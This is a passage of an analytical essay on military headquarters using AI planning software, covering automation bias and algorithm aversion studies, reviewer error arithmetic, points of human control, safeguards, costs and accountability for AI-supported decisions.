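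AI could partly make up for a shortage of experienced staff. If an inexperienced staff produces a workable plan half the time and the software does so 80% of the time, officers who accept every plan unread will do better on average than before. But they can't tell which plans are in the other 20%. Their mistakes may also coincide, because ten staffs that use the same software may all misread the same decoy, while ten weak staffs working by hand will make different errors. The War on the Rocks essay therefore expects Chinese headquarters to be attractive targets for deception and calls the approach a bet that the United States should not copy.

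The United States could unintentionally end up in a similar position. Battalion staffs already rely heavily on inexperienced lieutenants. If the Army gives these staffs planning software and then cuts the junior posts in which officers learn to plan, it too will be using software to compensate for weak officers.

### A pilot headquarters

The War on the Rocks essay proposes that the Pentagon choose one headquarters as a testbed for different staff designs. This is a sensible way to settle some of the argument, because existing trials mostly tested single tasks over days or weeks, not a whole headquarters that has lost some of its people. One headquarters would not prove much, because an unusually good commander might explain its success. The Pentagon could run the same exercise with a smaller AI-equipped staff and a conventional one, then have the two staffs swap designs and repeat the exercise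 with a new scenario.

The exercise should test how each staff copes with disruption. Evaluators could cut the network for six hours, remove a section chief without warning and insert false reports about the enemy, then compare how long each staff takes to notice the problem and how good its next plan is. They should test the smaller staff again after two years, when some of the officers who learned to plan by hand will have moved on. They should also count contractors, data teams and anyone helping from a distant base as part of each staff, because otherwise a staff could appear to shrink when its work had only moved elsewhere.

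## Do people check what the machine recommends?

A headquarters that lets software draft its plans needs its remaining officers to find the software's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies, can prevent them from doing so. An officer may accept a wrong recommendation, such as a route over a bridge that can't carry her tanks, which researchers call an error of commission. She may also make an error of omission by overlooking a problem the software didn't flag. For example, she might not call a battery about its ammunition because no low-stock warning appeared on her screen.

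People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, decided it was not. Simply telling officers to trust software less may therefore replace one kind of error with the other.

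### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used AI advice. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The experiment described some advisers as extensively tested and trained and others as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

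Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. This kind of advice contradicts people in about half of all rounds, however good they are at the task. So if participants rarely changed answers that the adviser confirmed, they changed nearly half of those it contradicted.

People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as beginners' overconfidence.

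Switching isn't necessarily a mistake, though. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would have given 2.5, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer. The curve shows how much people relied on the advice, and only indirectly how often it misled them. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that were correct when they followed AI advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased, which is a better sign that knowledge helps.

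### Cadets and serving officers

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the civilians in 18.2%. (The paper's lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are shares of all the trials counted, including those in which the advice was right.) Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it made little difference to them whether the adviser was human.

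Training may explain the gap between cadets and civilians, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove it. Their estimate adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI, but not for nationality or the three years between the two surveys. Most of the civilians were not American, and AI became much more familiar during those three years.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials (229 of 516) and civilians in 45%, and concludes that aversion is far more common than automation bias. This is doubtful, because only about half of the cadets' trials would have had correct advice, and they would have had to turn down almost nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, many cadets had already given the right answer and kept it, which would count as a rejection because the paper treats advice as followed only if somebody switches to it.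 Kahn and colleagues say they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, which would rule this out. But 236 cadets did five easy rounds each, 44% of them with AI advice, which makes about 520 trials before any such filter, so it seems that few or none were removed.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) provides better evidence for aversion. It describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a close replica of a real decision support system for targeting. The study's summary, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong aversion to the algorithm's advice, especially when an attack would cause heavy collateral damage. Adding explanations to the screen reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

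A survey of more senior officers points to similar caution. In October 2023, Lushenko asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to imagine a large war in which the Army adopts a new AI technology (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). Each officer read nine versions of the scenario, which differed in factors such as the technology's precision, its autonomy and the number of civilian deaths. The officers rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

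| Change in the scenario | Effect on trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Civilian deaths at the highest level instead of the lowest | −0.31 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| Highest precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

The first effect is large, about 1.25 points on the original five-point scale. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But an officer who says this in a survey may still approve a plan at 3 a.m. without reading the annexes. Lushenko measured stated trust, and he points out that his survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep in a real crisis.

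### How close is this to staff work?

Identifying an aircraft takes seconds and has one right answer, which participants could check against a guide in the easier rounds. A staff officer reviewing a plan has more time and can ask colleagues, but may have no single right answer to find and no guide to check. Wood and colleagues warn that criticisms of one military AI system may not apply to another. The same is true of reassuring results, so a cadet who resists bad advice about identifying an aircraft may still accept a bad supply estimate.

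In one respect, the experiments probably overstate how carefully people check advice. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, so they had something to compare it with. A planner who opens the software first has no plan of her own to compare with its output. The Army War College team that built on Donovan's unworkable draft was in this position.

The advice in the experiments was also wrong half the time, which would be unacceptable in a planning tool. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people make more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies. An officer may therefore check planning software less carefully after it has been right for 50 days.

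Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the aircraft task didn't measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. This is a serious gap for planning, where the worst mistake may be leaving something out, such as the cloud that the DASH 2 software didn't account for. A reviewer can check a stated fuel figure against the stock report, but she has no prompt to think of a river crossing that nobody considered.

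### Interface, training and organisation

How much officers check a machine's recommendations depends only partly on the officers themselves. In the CSET study *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) group the influences on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, into three levels: the user, the technical design and the organisation. Their examples are accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot for the user, incidents involving Boeing and Airbus aircraft for the design, and Army and Navy air defence for the organisation. They warn that the bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors, and recommend addressing it through training, design and processes.

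Training has to go beyond the basics. If Horowitz and Kahn's curve also describes how one person changes as she learns, a half-day introduction to AI could move an officer from the cautious 20% to the trusting 25%. Their survey compared different people at one time, so it can't establish this. An army could easily test it by giving officers some deliberately wrong recommendations before and after a course.

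Small features of the interface can also affect whether people check. Suppose a screen lets an officer accept a plan with one click but requires her to type a reason for rejecting it. When she is tired, she will probably accept more plans, including bad ones. Explanations help only if they make her look at the evidence. In the Israeli experiments, explanations encouraged more thought. But research that Kahn and colleagues cite in their West Point paper found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. It also found that the most effective designs get users to verify the output independently.

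Organisations can also teach people not to check, as the US Army did when it trained Patriot crews to trust the system. The West Point paper argues that if a headquarters instructs officers in its standing procedures to rely on software more than its accuracy warrants, an officer who does so is obeying an order, and the error belongs to whoever wrote the procedures.

This distinction affects how to interpret Lavender, an Israeli system that suggested suspected fighters in Gaza as targets. Early reports claimed operators had only seconds to decide on each target. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, and that Israel's use of the system reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. If so, training operators to be more sceptical would have made less difference than changing those levels.

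### Six thousand options

Even a well-trained and sceptical officer can't check more options than she has time to read. One DASH 2 tool produced about 6,000 options in an hour. Reading them at one minute each would take 100 person-hours, so keeping up with the tool would require 100 officers. One minute may be enough to check whether a weapon suits a target, but it is far too short to check a brigade's course of action.

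An officer with one hour can read 60 of the 6,000 options, or 1%. Suppose 600 of the options are wrong. If she picks her 60 at random, about six will be wrong, and if she catches 60% of errors, she will find three or four. That gives her a rough idea of how reliable the software is, but almost all of the 600 wrong options remain.

She could instead read only the ten plans that the software ranks highest, which takes ten minutes. But mistakes can push a plan up the ranking. A plan that leaves out a fuel shortage will look faster than one that allows for it, and a plan that omits the enemy's artillery will look safer. More than one of the top ten may therefore be wrong, even if exactly one in ten of all 6,000 plans is wrong. For the same reason, a low error rate in a random sample doesn't show that the shortlist is sound.

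### What gets past a reviewer

Reviewers miss some errors even when they read everything. In an invented example, software makes 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and a reviewer catches six of those ten, so four get through. Whether a second reviewer would catch most of the remaining four depends heavily on how independent the two reviewers are.

| Who reviews the recommendations | Wrong ones that get through, per 100 |
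|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 |
| One reviewer | 4 |
| A second, independent reviewer of equal skill | 1.6 |
| A second reviewer who sees the first approval and misses 80% of what remains | 3.2 |
| A second reviewer who doesn't see the approval but has the same blind spots | 3.2 |

In the fourth row, the second signature removes less than one error per 100 recommendations, even though it looks like a safeguard. The reviewer may assume that a colleague has already checked the difficult parts.

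The last row shows that hiding the first approval may not be enough. Suppose five of the ten errors are obvious and five are subtle, and each reviewer catches all of the obvious ones but only 20% of the subtle ones, which is still 60% overall. The first reviewer leaves four errors, all subtle, and the second catches 20% of those, leaving 3.2. This can happen when both reviewers are infantry officers who forget about the weather. A second reviewer from another specialty would probably catch more of the remaining errors, even if she were no better on average.

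Extra reviewers also sometimes reject good recommendations. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of the 90 good recommendations, one reviewer discards nine and two independent reviewers discard about 17. A headquarters with plenty of alternatives can do without those recommendations, but one that urgently needs ammunition may not be able to. The second review also takes as many hours as the first.

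People may check less as software improves, but this does not necessarily make the results worse. If two recommendations in 100 are wrong and the reviewer trusts the software so much that she catches only 20% of them, 1.6 get through, the same number as with two careful, independent reviewers and the less accurate software. An army that cares only about the number of bad plans could reasonably accept this. But the reviewer now removes 0.4 errors per 100 recommendations instead of six, so her approval has become close to a formality. If an enemy learns to deceive the software and the error rate returns to ten in 100, eight errors will get through unless she notices the change.

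### Losing the ability to plan

Officers who stop building plans may gradually lose the ability to judge them. Wilcox and Metcalf state that users' ability to think critically and creatively will erode as they become comfortable with AI or dependent on it. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* similarly describes people becoming cognitively dependent as they hand over the work of acquiring, storing and retrieving information. Both claims are plausible, since skills like planning usually need practice, but they are predictions. Even if a wargame shows that a bad draft misled a team that day, it can't show that the team's members had become worse planners.

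The experiments on AI advice measured how people responded to a recommendation within a few minutes. None followed officers for a year to see whether regular use of the software changed how well they planned without it.

These studies offer some indirect evidence of what might happen if skill declined. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, less skilled people relied more on the machine. Those who got every practice round wrong switched answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. That could be reasonable for someone who knows she is bad at the task. In the West Point comparison, practice scores did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice.

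The possible effect is large enough to be worth measuring. If the reviewer in the earlier example caught 40% of wrong recommendations instead of 60%, six wrong recommendations in every 100 would get through instead of four, even with the same software. An army could have two similar groups of officers plan an operation by hand, give only one group the software for a year, and then test both again without it. It should also ask them to find errors in a finished plan, because officers might become slower at writing plans but stay good at criticising them.

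Testing experienced officers and new lieutenants separately would be useful. A major who planned by hand for ten years may regain that skill after a few weeks of practice, but a lieutenant who has only edited drafts produced by software never learned it.

### Staffs without software

The best reply to these worries is that staffs make similar mistakes without software. Officers copy last year's plan, overlook the weather and defer to their superiors. Lushenko notes that soldiers work in a hierarchy in which they obey orders reflexively. The US Army tells staffs to keep the commander's wishes out of their analysis, which suggests that they don't always do so. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that the assumed superiority of human judgement doesn't hold up under scrutiny. It also describes a last-moment human override as the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's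 error.

Horowitz and Kahn's results support part of this reply. People followed the well-trained human analyst most, ahead of the well-tested AI. Even participants with perfect practice scores switched their answers about 24% of the time for the analyst and about 20% for the AI, although both advisers were wrong half the time. A fair test of planning software should therefore compare it with a real staff, including junior officers who are afraid to speak up.

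Software could even help the lieutenant, who may find it easier to tell a colonel that the software has flagged a fuel problem than that he has found one himself. But deference to rank and deference to machines can reinforce each other. If the colonel has already approved the software's plan, or has told everyone how good the software is, the lieutenant has to challenge both the software's output and the colonel's judgment. He is then like the second reviewer in the reviewer example, who sees the first approval, and he may well miss more than 80% of the remaining errors, or notice one and keep quiet.

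## What arrangements keep the choice with a person?

A signature at the end of the process is a weak form of control if reviewers miss mistakes and juniors sometimes keep quiet about the ones they find. People also need to make earlier decisions, such as what the software should aim for, and later ones, such as when a convoy should turn back. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) treats meaningful deliberation as a precondition of human control. By that standard, an officer who accepts the only plan on her screen does not control it.

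### Eight points of control

A person can exercise control at eight points or more, and can lose it at any of them while keeping the power to approve.

| Point | Who should decide | What that person must know | How control slips away despite approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | The commander | What the higher headquarters wants, and why | The software misreads the order and plans for a slightly different mission |
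| Weights | The commander | What an hour's delay or a lost truck would mean for this mission | Last week's weights, or the vendor's, are still in place |
| Constraints | The specialist concerned, such as an engineer for bridges | Which limits are physical and which are preferences | An outdated limit removes the best option |
| Data | The section that owns the figures | How old each report is and who sent it | The reviewer checks the plan against the same wrong figures |
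| Shortlist | A staff officer who can ask for more options | What the software removed, and why | Three nearly identical plans look like a choice |
| Choice | The officer or commander with authority at that level | How the options differ and what would change their order | She has one option and no time to ask for another |
| Execution | The officer running the operation | What the software may change without asking | Small automatic changes add up to a plan she never saw |
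| Halt | The person closest to the danger, and those above | How to stop safely and what happens next | She can stop the software but has nothing to replace it with |

Annett and Giordano (2026) similarly argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that by filtering information, AI shapes which options look feasible to a commander. They want military doctrine to specify where AI informs or speeds up the commander's decisions.

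The commander should set the weights for ranking the options before she sees any of them, because otherwise she may adjust the weights until her favourite comes first. But people sometimes discover what they care about only when they face a real choice, so the software could let her change the weights afterwards, as long as it keeps both sets and shows how the ranking changed.

Constraints need an owner because some are fixed and others can be changed. If a bridge can carry only 30 tonnes, no commander can raise that limit. "No convoys after dark" is a preference that someone turned into a rule, and a commander can relax it if the mission justifies the risk. The software will treat both the same way unless someone labels them.

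A headquarters cannot halt a planning system as easily as an air-defence crew can switch off automatic fire. If it stops its supply software at midnight, it still needs a delivery plan for the morning.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

A quick safeguard is to have an officer write down which option she expects to choose, and what would change her mind, before the software shows its answer. Two sentences would be enough. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) recommends adding friction at the point where AI enters a decision, and warns that a human in the loop stops being useful once she treats the machine's suggestion as unchallengeable.

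There is some evidence for having people answer before they see the AI's answer. Participants did this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). In the 206 cases where the two answers differed, they switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they had been least confident in their own and 36% of the time when they had been most confident. But this analysis was exploratory, covered only 27 participants and did not compare them with people who saw the AI's answer first. A confident officer may also resist good advice. The participants in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment answered first too, and many still followed wrong advice.

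The software should also show what it removed. For each constraint, it might show only the best plan that failed that constraint alone. If one of these plans scores far above the shortlist, someone should ask whether the constraint it failed is still correct. A list of thousands of rejected plans would be useless, and *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) cites research in which more information improved decisions up to a point and then made them worse.

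Next to the ranking, the screen can show the weight at which the top option changes. In the earlier scoring example, with the weight on supply economy fixed at 0.2, option A leads only while the weight on speed is above about 0.44. A commander who set it at 0.5 would see that a small reduction would put another option first. The case for both displays is based on arithmetic, and a related experiment gives reason not to expect too much from them. *From Text to Trust* (2025) compared three versions of a decision aid, including two that presented a language model's analysis in different ways. People used them to predict incomes and reoffending, and neither their accuracy nor their reliance on wrong advice differed significantly between versions.

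Showing how confident the software is can help people judge when to trust it, but only if the confidence score is itself reliable. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an earlier experiment on housing estimates in which such scores helped people make that judgment. However, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that AI classifiers can be wrong with high confidence.

The age of the data seems even more obviously worth showing, since a day-old stock report can leave a battery without shells. Yet it backfired in a US Army experiment. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, had 60 people guide a simulated convoy with help from a route-planning agent. In each of three missions, the agent suggested six changes of route, two of them wrong. One group saw only the suggestion, another also saw the reason for it, and a third saw the reason and how many hours old the information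 was. (Three other recruits fell asleep during their sessions, so the work was evidently dull.)

Seeing the reason made people less likely to accept wrong routes. Also showing them the age of the information made them more complacent again, which Wright and colleagues attribute to ambiguity. That makes sense, because someone who learns that a report of an ambush is four hours old still doesn't know whether the ambushers have left. In a second experiment, people also had information about the alternative route. Reasons then made little difference, but seeing the age of the information still appeared to encourage complacency.

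Despite this result, a headquarters should still show the age of its data. It could attach an instruction to the number, such as "confirm any threat report more than four hours old before using it", so the officer knows how to handle the ambiguity. Nobody tested that version in these experiments, but the Army could test it cheaply with the same simulation.

Another safeguard is to appoint someone to find faults in the plan. The closest evidence, on prompts that ask the decision-maker to reflect, is mixed. *First Impressions* cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), reflective questions prompted people to think more critically, but people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, nevertheless wants planning exercises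 to include mandatory reflection phases.

A separate reviewer might do better than a prompt, especially if he comes from another specialty and hasn't seen the first officer's approval. A lieutenant assigned to find faults that night looks bad if he reports none, so he may raise trivial objections. The headquarters can test for this by occasionally planting a serious error and seeing whether he finds it.

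Random audits are instead meant to detect when the software or its reviewers have got worse. Auditors should sample approved orders, because mistakes can push a plan up the ranking and so make it more likely to be approved. Suppose an auditor checks 20 approved orders a week, recognises every error, and starts an investigation if she finds two or more. If 2% of orders are wrong, she will start a needless investigation in about 6% of weeks. If bad data or enemy deception raises the error rate to 10%, she has a 61% chance of starting an investigation in the first week and an 85% chance within two weeks.

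An auditor can review an officer's decision only if the system records what the officer saw, including the weights, the age of the data, the shortlist and the options the system removed. Software can record all of this automatically, as well as the time between opening a plan and approving it. The officer has to supply the reason for her decision, preferably in one sentence of her own. If every reason is "concur with system", or if she approved a 12-page plan after nine seconds, the auditor has evidence that the officer may not have exercised her own judgment.

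Finally, staffs should regularly plan without the system. *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on AI in defence, calls it essential that training covers unusual cases in which people must go back to older ways of working. Little direct evidence shows how often officers need such practice. A headquarters that planned one routine convoy in ten by hand would at least learn how often its own officers need it, and could compare their plans with the software's.

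### Who may decide what

Most decisions don't need all of these safeguards. A headquarters can grade authority by how much harm a mistake would do and how long people would have to undo it.

| Decision | If it is wrong | Time to undo it | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder routine spare parts | Some waste or a late repair | Usually days | Software acts within a set limit |
| Change the order of stops on an approved road | A delay | Minutes or hours | Software acts unless the convoy commander refuses |
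| Use a new convoy route | The convoy may lose trucks and crews | Until the last safe place to turn round | An officer approves |
| Decide which unit goes short | A unit may fail in its mission or lose soldiers | Often none once the trucks have left | The commander chooses between workable alternatives |

A decision can move down this table without anyone noticing. If the software orders 40 gearboxes, each within its rules, they may fill trucks meant for shells, and a unit will go short although no commander chose that. A daily limit on the truck space that automatic orders can use would prevent this. Authority should also depend on whether an order can still be cancelled. A clerk can cancel an ammunition order at noon, but not after the trucks leave at 18:00.

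*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) defends delegation within limits of this kind, arguing that armed forces assign responsibility through command and don't expect a commander to supervise every movement. It describes an unmanned ground vehicle that offers its commander several options, with the risks of each in time, exposure to the enemy and mechanical failure. She picks one and the vehicle carries it out. This is a scenario rather than a trial, so it doesn't show whether she would notice a badly estimated risk. Grading can also protect junior officers from too much control by their superiors. Matei and Reed warn that a detailed view of the battlefield may tempt senior commanders to closely supervise every tactical decision.

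The British directive also sets levels of authority, but for approving uses of AI rather than individual decisions. Organisations within the ministry can approve uses with minor or moderate ethical risk. Major risks need approval at the level of defence as a whole, and severe or critical ones go to one of the ministry's top civil servants or, exceptionally, to ministers. A logistics tool might be rated a moderate risk, yet its output could one night determine which battalion runs out of ammunition. The rating is also based on the assumption that safeguards work as intended, so it won't change if reviewers stop reading what they are meant to check. A headquarters therefore needs its own levels of authority for daily decisions.

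### One convoy, from order to audit

Suppose a brigade has to send shells to a battalion that expects to run low at about 03:00. A captain in the supply section calls the battalion and learns that 03:00 is an estimate, so she enters speed as a criterion instead of making the time a constraint. That morning the commander had set the weights at 0.5 for speed, 0.3 for troop safety and 0.2 for supply economy.

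The options have the same ratings as A, B and C in the scoring example. A is the valley road, which is fast but exposed. B is a longer road through the hills. C is to wait for a convoy that leaves at dawn. C is the safest and most economical option because the convoy is large and escorted and has room to spare.

Before seeing the software's output, the captain writes that she expects to choose A unless something has changed in the valley since the afternoon. The software also ranks A first. It shows that it removed a southern road because of a weak bridge, which the engineers inspected that morning. If the brigade required only her approval, the trucks would now take the valley road.

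The screen also shows that A's safety rating depends on a threat report that is nine hours old, and the brigade's rule is to confirm anything older than four hours. A sergeant from the intelligence section, whose job that night is to find faults, calls to confirm the report. He learns that drones hit two vehicles in the valley at dusk, and the captain agrees to lower A's safety rating from 4 to 2.

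| Option | Speed | Troop safety | Supply economy | First score | Score after the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: valley road | 9 | 4, then 2 | 5 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| B: hill road | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| C: wait for dawn | 4 | 8 | 9 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

B now leads narrowly. With economy still at 0.2, it stays first only while the weight on speed is between about 0.47 and 0.53, and changing one of its ratings by a single point could put it behind C. The score alone can't settle the choice, so the captain has to consider what each option would mean. C might leave the battalion without shells for several hours before dawn, and only the commander may decide that a unit goes short. B is a new route, which the captain can approve herself. She chooses B and writes, "Valley attacked at dusk, and dawn may be too late."

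Her approval covers a particular version of the plan. The software may reroute the trucks around a blocked village street, but it needs her approval to switch them back to the valley. The convoy commander can call off the trip at any time. If he does so before the crossroads halfway along, he will turn round. After it, he will drive on to a defended village, because stopping on an open road could be more dangerous than continuing. He also has instructions to stay on the hill road if the radio fails.

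If the auditor draws this order for review the next morning, she can see both rankings, the sergeant's correction and the captain's reason, and can ask why the software was still using a nine-hour-old report.

### Who has time for all this?

All these safeguards take people and time, and the brigade bought the software because it was short of people or time. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record the same problem in terms of money, noting that "Responsible AI is not free" and mentioning the cost of training, skills and technical assurance.

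In the convoy example, suppose the captain spent 5 minutes on her own answer, the sergeant 15 on finding faults, and the captain another 10 on choosing and recording her reason. That is half an hour of staff time. Suppose also that the brigade makes 40 supply decisions a day, and that the software has cut the time for each from an hour to 10 minutes. That saves about 33 hours a day before any extra checks.

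| Policy | Hours of checking a day | Hours still saved |
|---|---|---|
| No extra checks | 0 | 33 |
| Full checks on all 40 decisions | 20 | 13 |
| Full checks on the 4 most consequential, and audits of 4 others at random | 4 | 29 |

Checking only the consequential decisions keeps most of the saving, but someone must identify those four. If the software sorts them, a missing fact can make a dangerous route look routine, and nobody will check it. Simple rules are safer. Under these rules, a person would review any new road, any unit that falls below a day's supply, and any order that can't be cancelled within an hour. The random audits can show whether the rules miss anything.

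Another reply is to spend the saved time on review. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to free people from the mechanics of scheduling so that they can concentrate on oversight, and also to reduce the number of people needed. Both can happen, but each saved hour can go to only one of them. If the brigade removes four posts because it saves 33 hours a day, it has about one hour a day left for checks. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn of pressure for such cuts. They add that faster processes rarely bring much improvement unless the organisation also adapts who decides, validates and oversees.

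The brigade could also accept a slower pace. This often causes less delay than it seems to, because a faster plan helps only if the unit can act on it sooner. If loading the trucks takes 90 minutes, the captain and the sergeant can finish their half-hour of checks before the convoy is ready to leave. The same half-hour would be intolerable for a crew facing drones, and it would prolong the shortage for a battery that is already out of shells. For those cases, the brigade has to check the settings and stock levels in advance.

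The best policy for most headquarters is probably to check consequential decisions fully, audit a sample of the rest, and keep enough posts to do both. Each headquarters would have to measure whether that leaves a worthwhile saving. If it normally takes an hour to verify a plan that an officer could have written in 50 minutes, the software isn't helping with that task.

### What armed forces have adopted

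The UK Ministry of Defence has published some of the more detailed rules, and its AI directive explicitly covers software for developing courses of action and planning logistics. Documents made with AI must be labelled as such, and where AI advises an operator, staff should identify other sources of information. Projects must analyse how they divide work between people and machines, so that people remain in control and accountable. If a system behaves outside acceptable limits, the ministry must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

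Each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The directive requires these organisations to provide an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. This is useful, but an annual statement is much less frequent than a weekly check of approved orders. The directive also requires monitoring of a system's performance and fresh assurance when a model changes. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that this has yet to lead to concrete procurement arrangements.

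An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, offers five draft procedures for individual units because formal doctrine has not yet appeared. Units can try such drafts quickly, but neighbouring headquarters may end up with different rules for the same software.

The United States has extensive guidance on responsible AI but a gap in how it buys software. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applied the Pentagon's software acquisition process to a hypothetical targeting programme. The process required no document dedicated to human oversight, and the programme could move from planning to execution without a check that oversight would work. A programme manager could choose to add the document and the check. Otherwise, the headquarters that receives the software may find that the software never stored the discarded options, and by then changing it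 may be expensive.

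## Who is accountable, and under which rules?

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. When an AI-supported plan goes wrong, that duty may fall on the commander who approved it, the state whose forces carried it out, the staff officer who advised on it, or the company that built the software. Different rules apply to each, so an inquiry can clear one and find another at fault.

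### Four kinds of responsibility

A commander answers to her superiors for almost everything her unit does, and they can remove her simply because they have lost confidence in her, but punishing her requires more. Under American military law, a court martial can convict an officer of dereliction if she neglected a duty that she knew about or should have known about, so carelessness is enough. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, although some international judges have also accepted recklessness, the conscious taking of a serious and unjustified risk. A commander can also be guilty because of her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and did nothing. That doctrine is hard to apply to software because a program can't commit a crime, so there may be no crime that she failed to prevent.

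A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when soldiers exceed their orders. If their conduct breaches an international obligation, the state owes reparation, whether or not anyone identifies a guilty individual. Governments often pay without admitting a breach. In 1996, for example, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when USS Vincennes shot down their airliner, but it did not accept legal liability.

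A staff officer is responsible for his advice. He should check his figures, state his assumptions and pass on his doubts. If he does that honestly, the commander is responsible for the choice. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes how British targeting doctrine divides the advice between a legal adviser, who says whether a strike could comply with international law, and a policy adviser, who says whether it should go ahead, since a lawful strike can still split a coalition or turn a local community against the force. If software merges both questions into one score, neither adviser has to defend an answer to his own question.

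A developer is responsible for defects, such as a product that does not do what the contract requires, but outsiders have great difficulty suing American companies over military products. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected contractors from liability if their products met reasonably precise specifications approved by the government and they had disclosed the dangers they knew of. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court rejected claims by relatives of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655, which the USS Vincennes had shot down. The claims were against both the government and companies that had worked on the ship's Aegis system. The government, as the customer, is therefore usually the only party that can make a developer repair a defect or pay for it.

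### Why a ranked list makes fault harder to prove

An inquiry has to ask each party a different question, and a ranked list can make all of them harder to answer.

| Party | What an inquiry asks | Why the answer may be unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | What did she know about this option? | Somebody recorded a doubt in a database, but it never reached her screen |
| State | Could its forces feasibly have checked more? | Nobody recorded how much time the staff had for each option |
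| Staff officer | What did he advise? | He forwarded the software's ranking without adding a view of his own |
| Developer | Did the software have a defect? | Old data, a badly chosen weight and a coding error can all produce the same ranking |

The commander's knowledge is the hardest element to assess. Suppose she approves a list of 1,000 recommendations, and earlier audits showed that two in every 1,000 are seriously wrong. If errors are independent, there is an 86% chance that the list contains at least one serious error, so she can be fairly sure that she is approving a mistake, but she doesn't know which item is wrong. The risk for any particular item is only 0.2%, which few courts would call substantial.

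Suppose that one recommendation depends on a seven-year-old photograph, and that audits found one in five such recommendations to be wrong. If the screen showed the photograph's age, the person who approved the recommendation accepted that risk, but if it didn't, she had reason to think the risk was one in 500. Without a record of what the screen showed, a prosecutor can't prove she was reckless, and she can't prove she was misled.

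Fault is also harder to establish when an officer was following standing procedures by relying on the software, because whoever wrote those procedures may be responsible for the error.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm caused by machines that learn. He argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can control or predict it, and that the makers and users of a learning machine partly lose that ability. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007, saying it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for an attack that neither had chosen, and pointless to blame the weapon, which can't be punished.

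Sparrow was writing about weapons that choose their own targets, and Wood and colleagues show why his conclusion may not apply to decision-support software. The objections they collect against such software are about people making bad decisions. The software may frame the question misleadingly, encourage people to act when waiting would be better, or leave them with less control than they appear to have. Someone always approves the plan, but that person may have contributed too little to deserve the blame.

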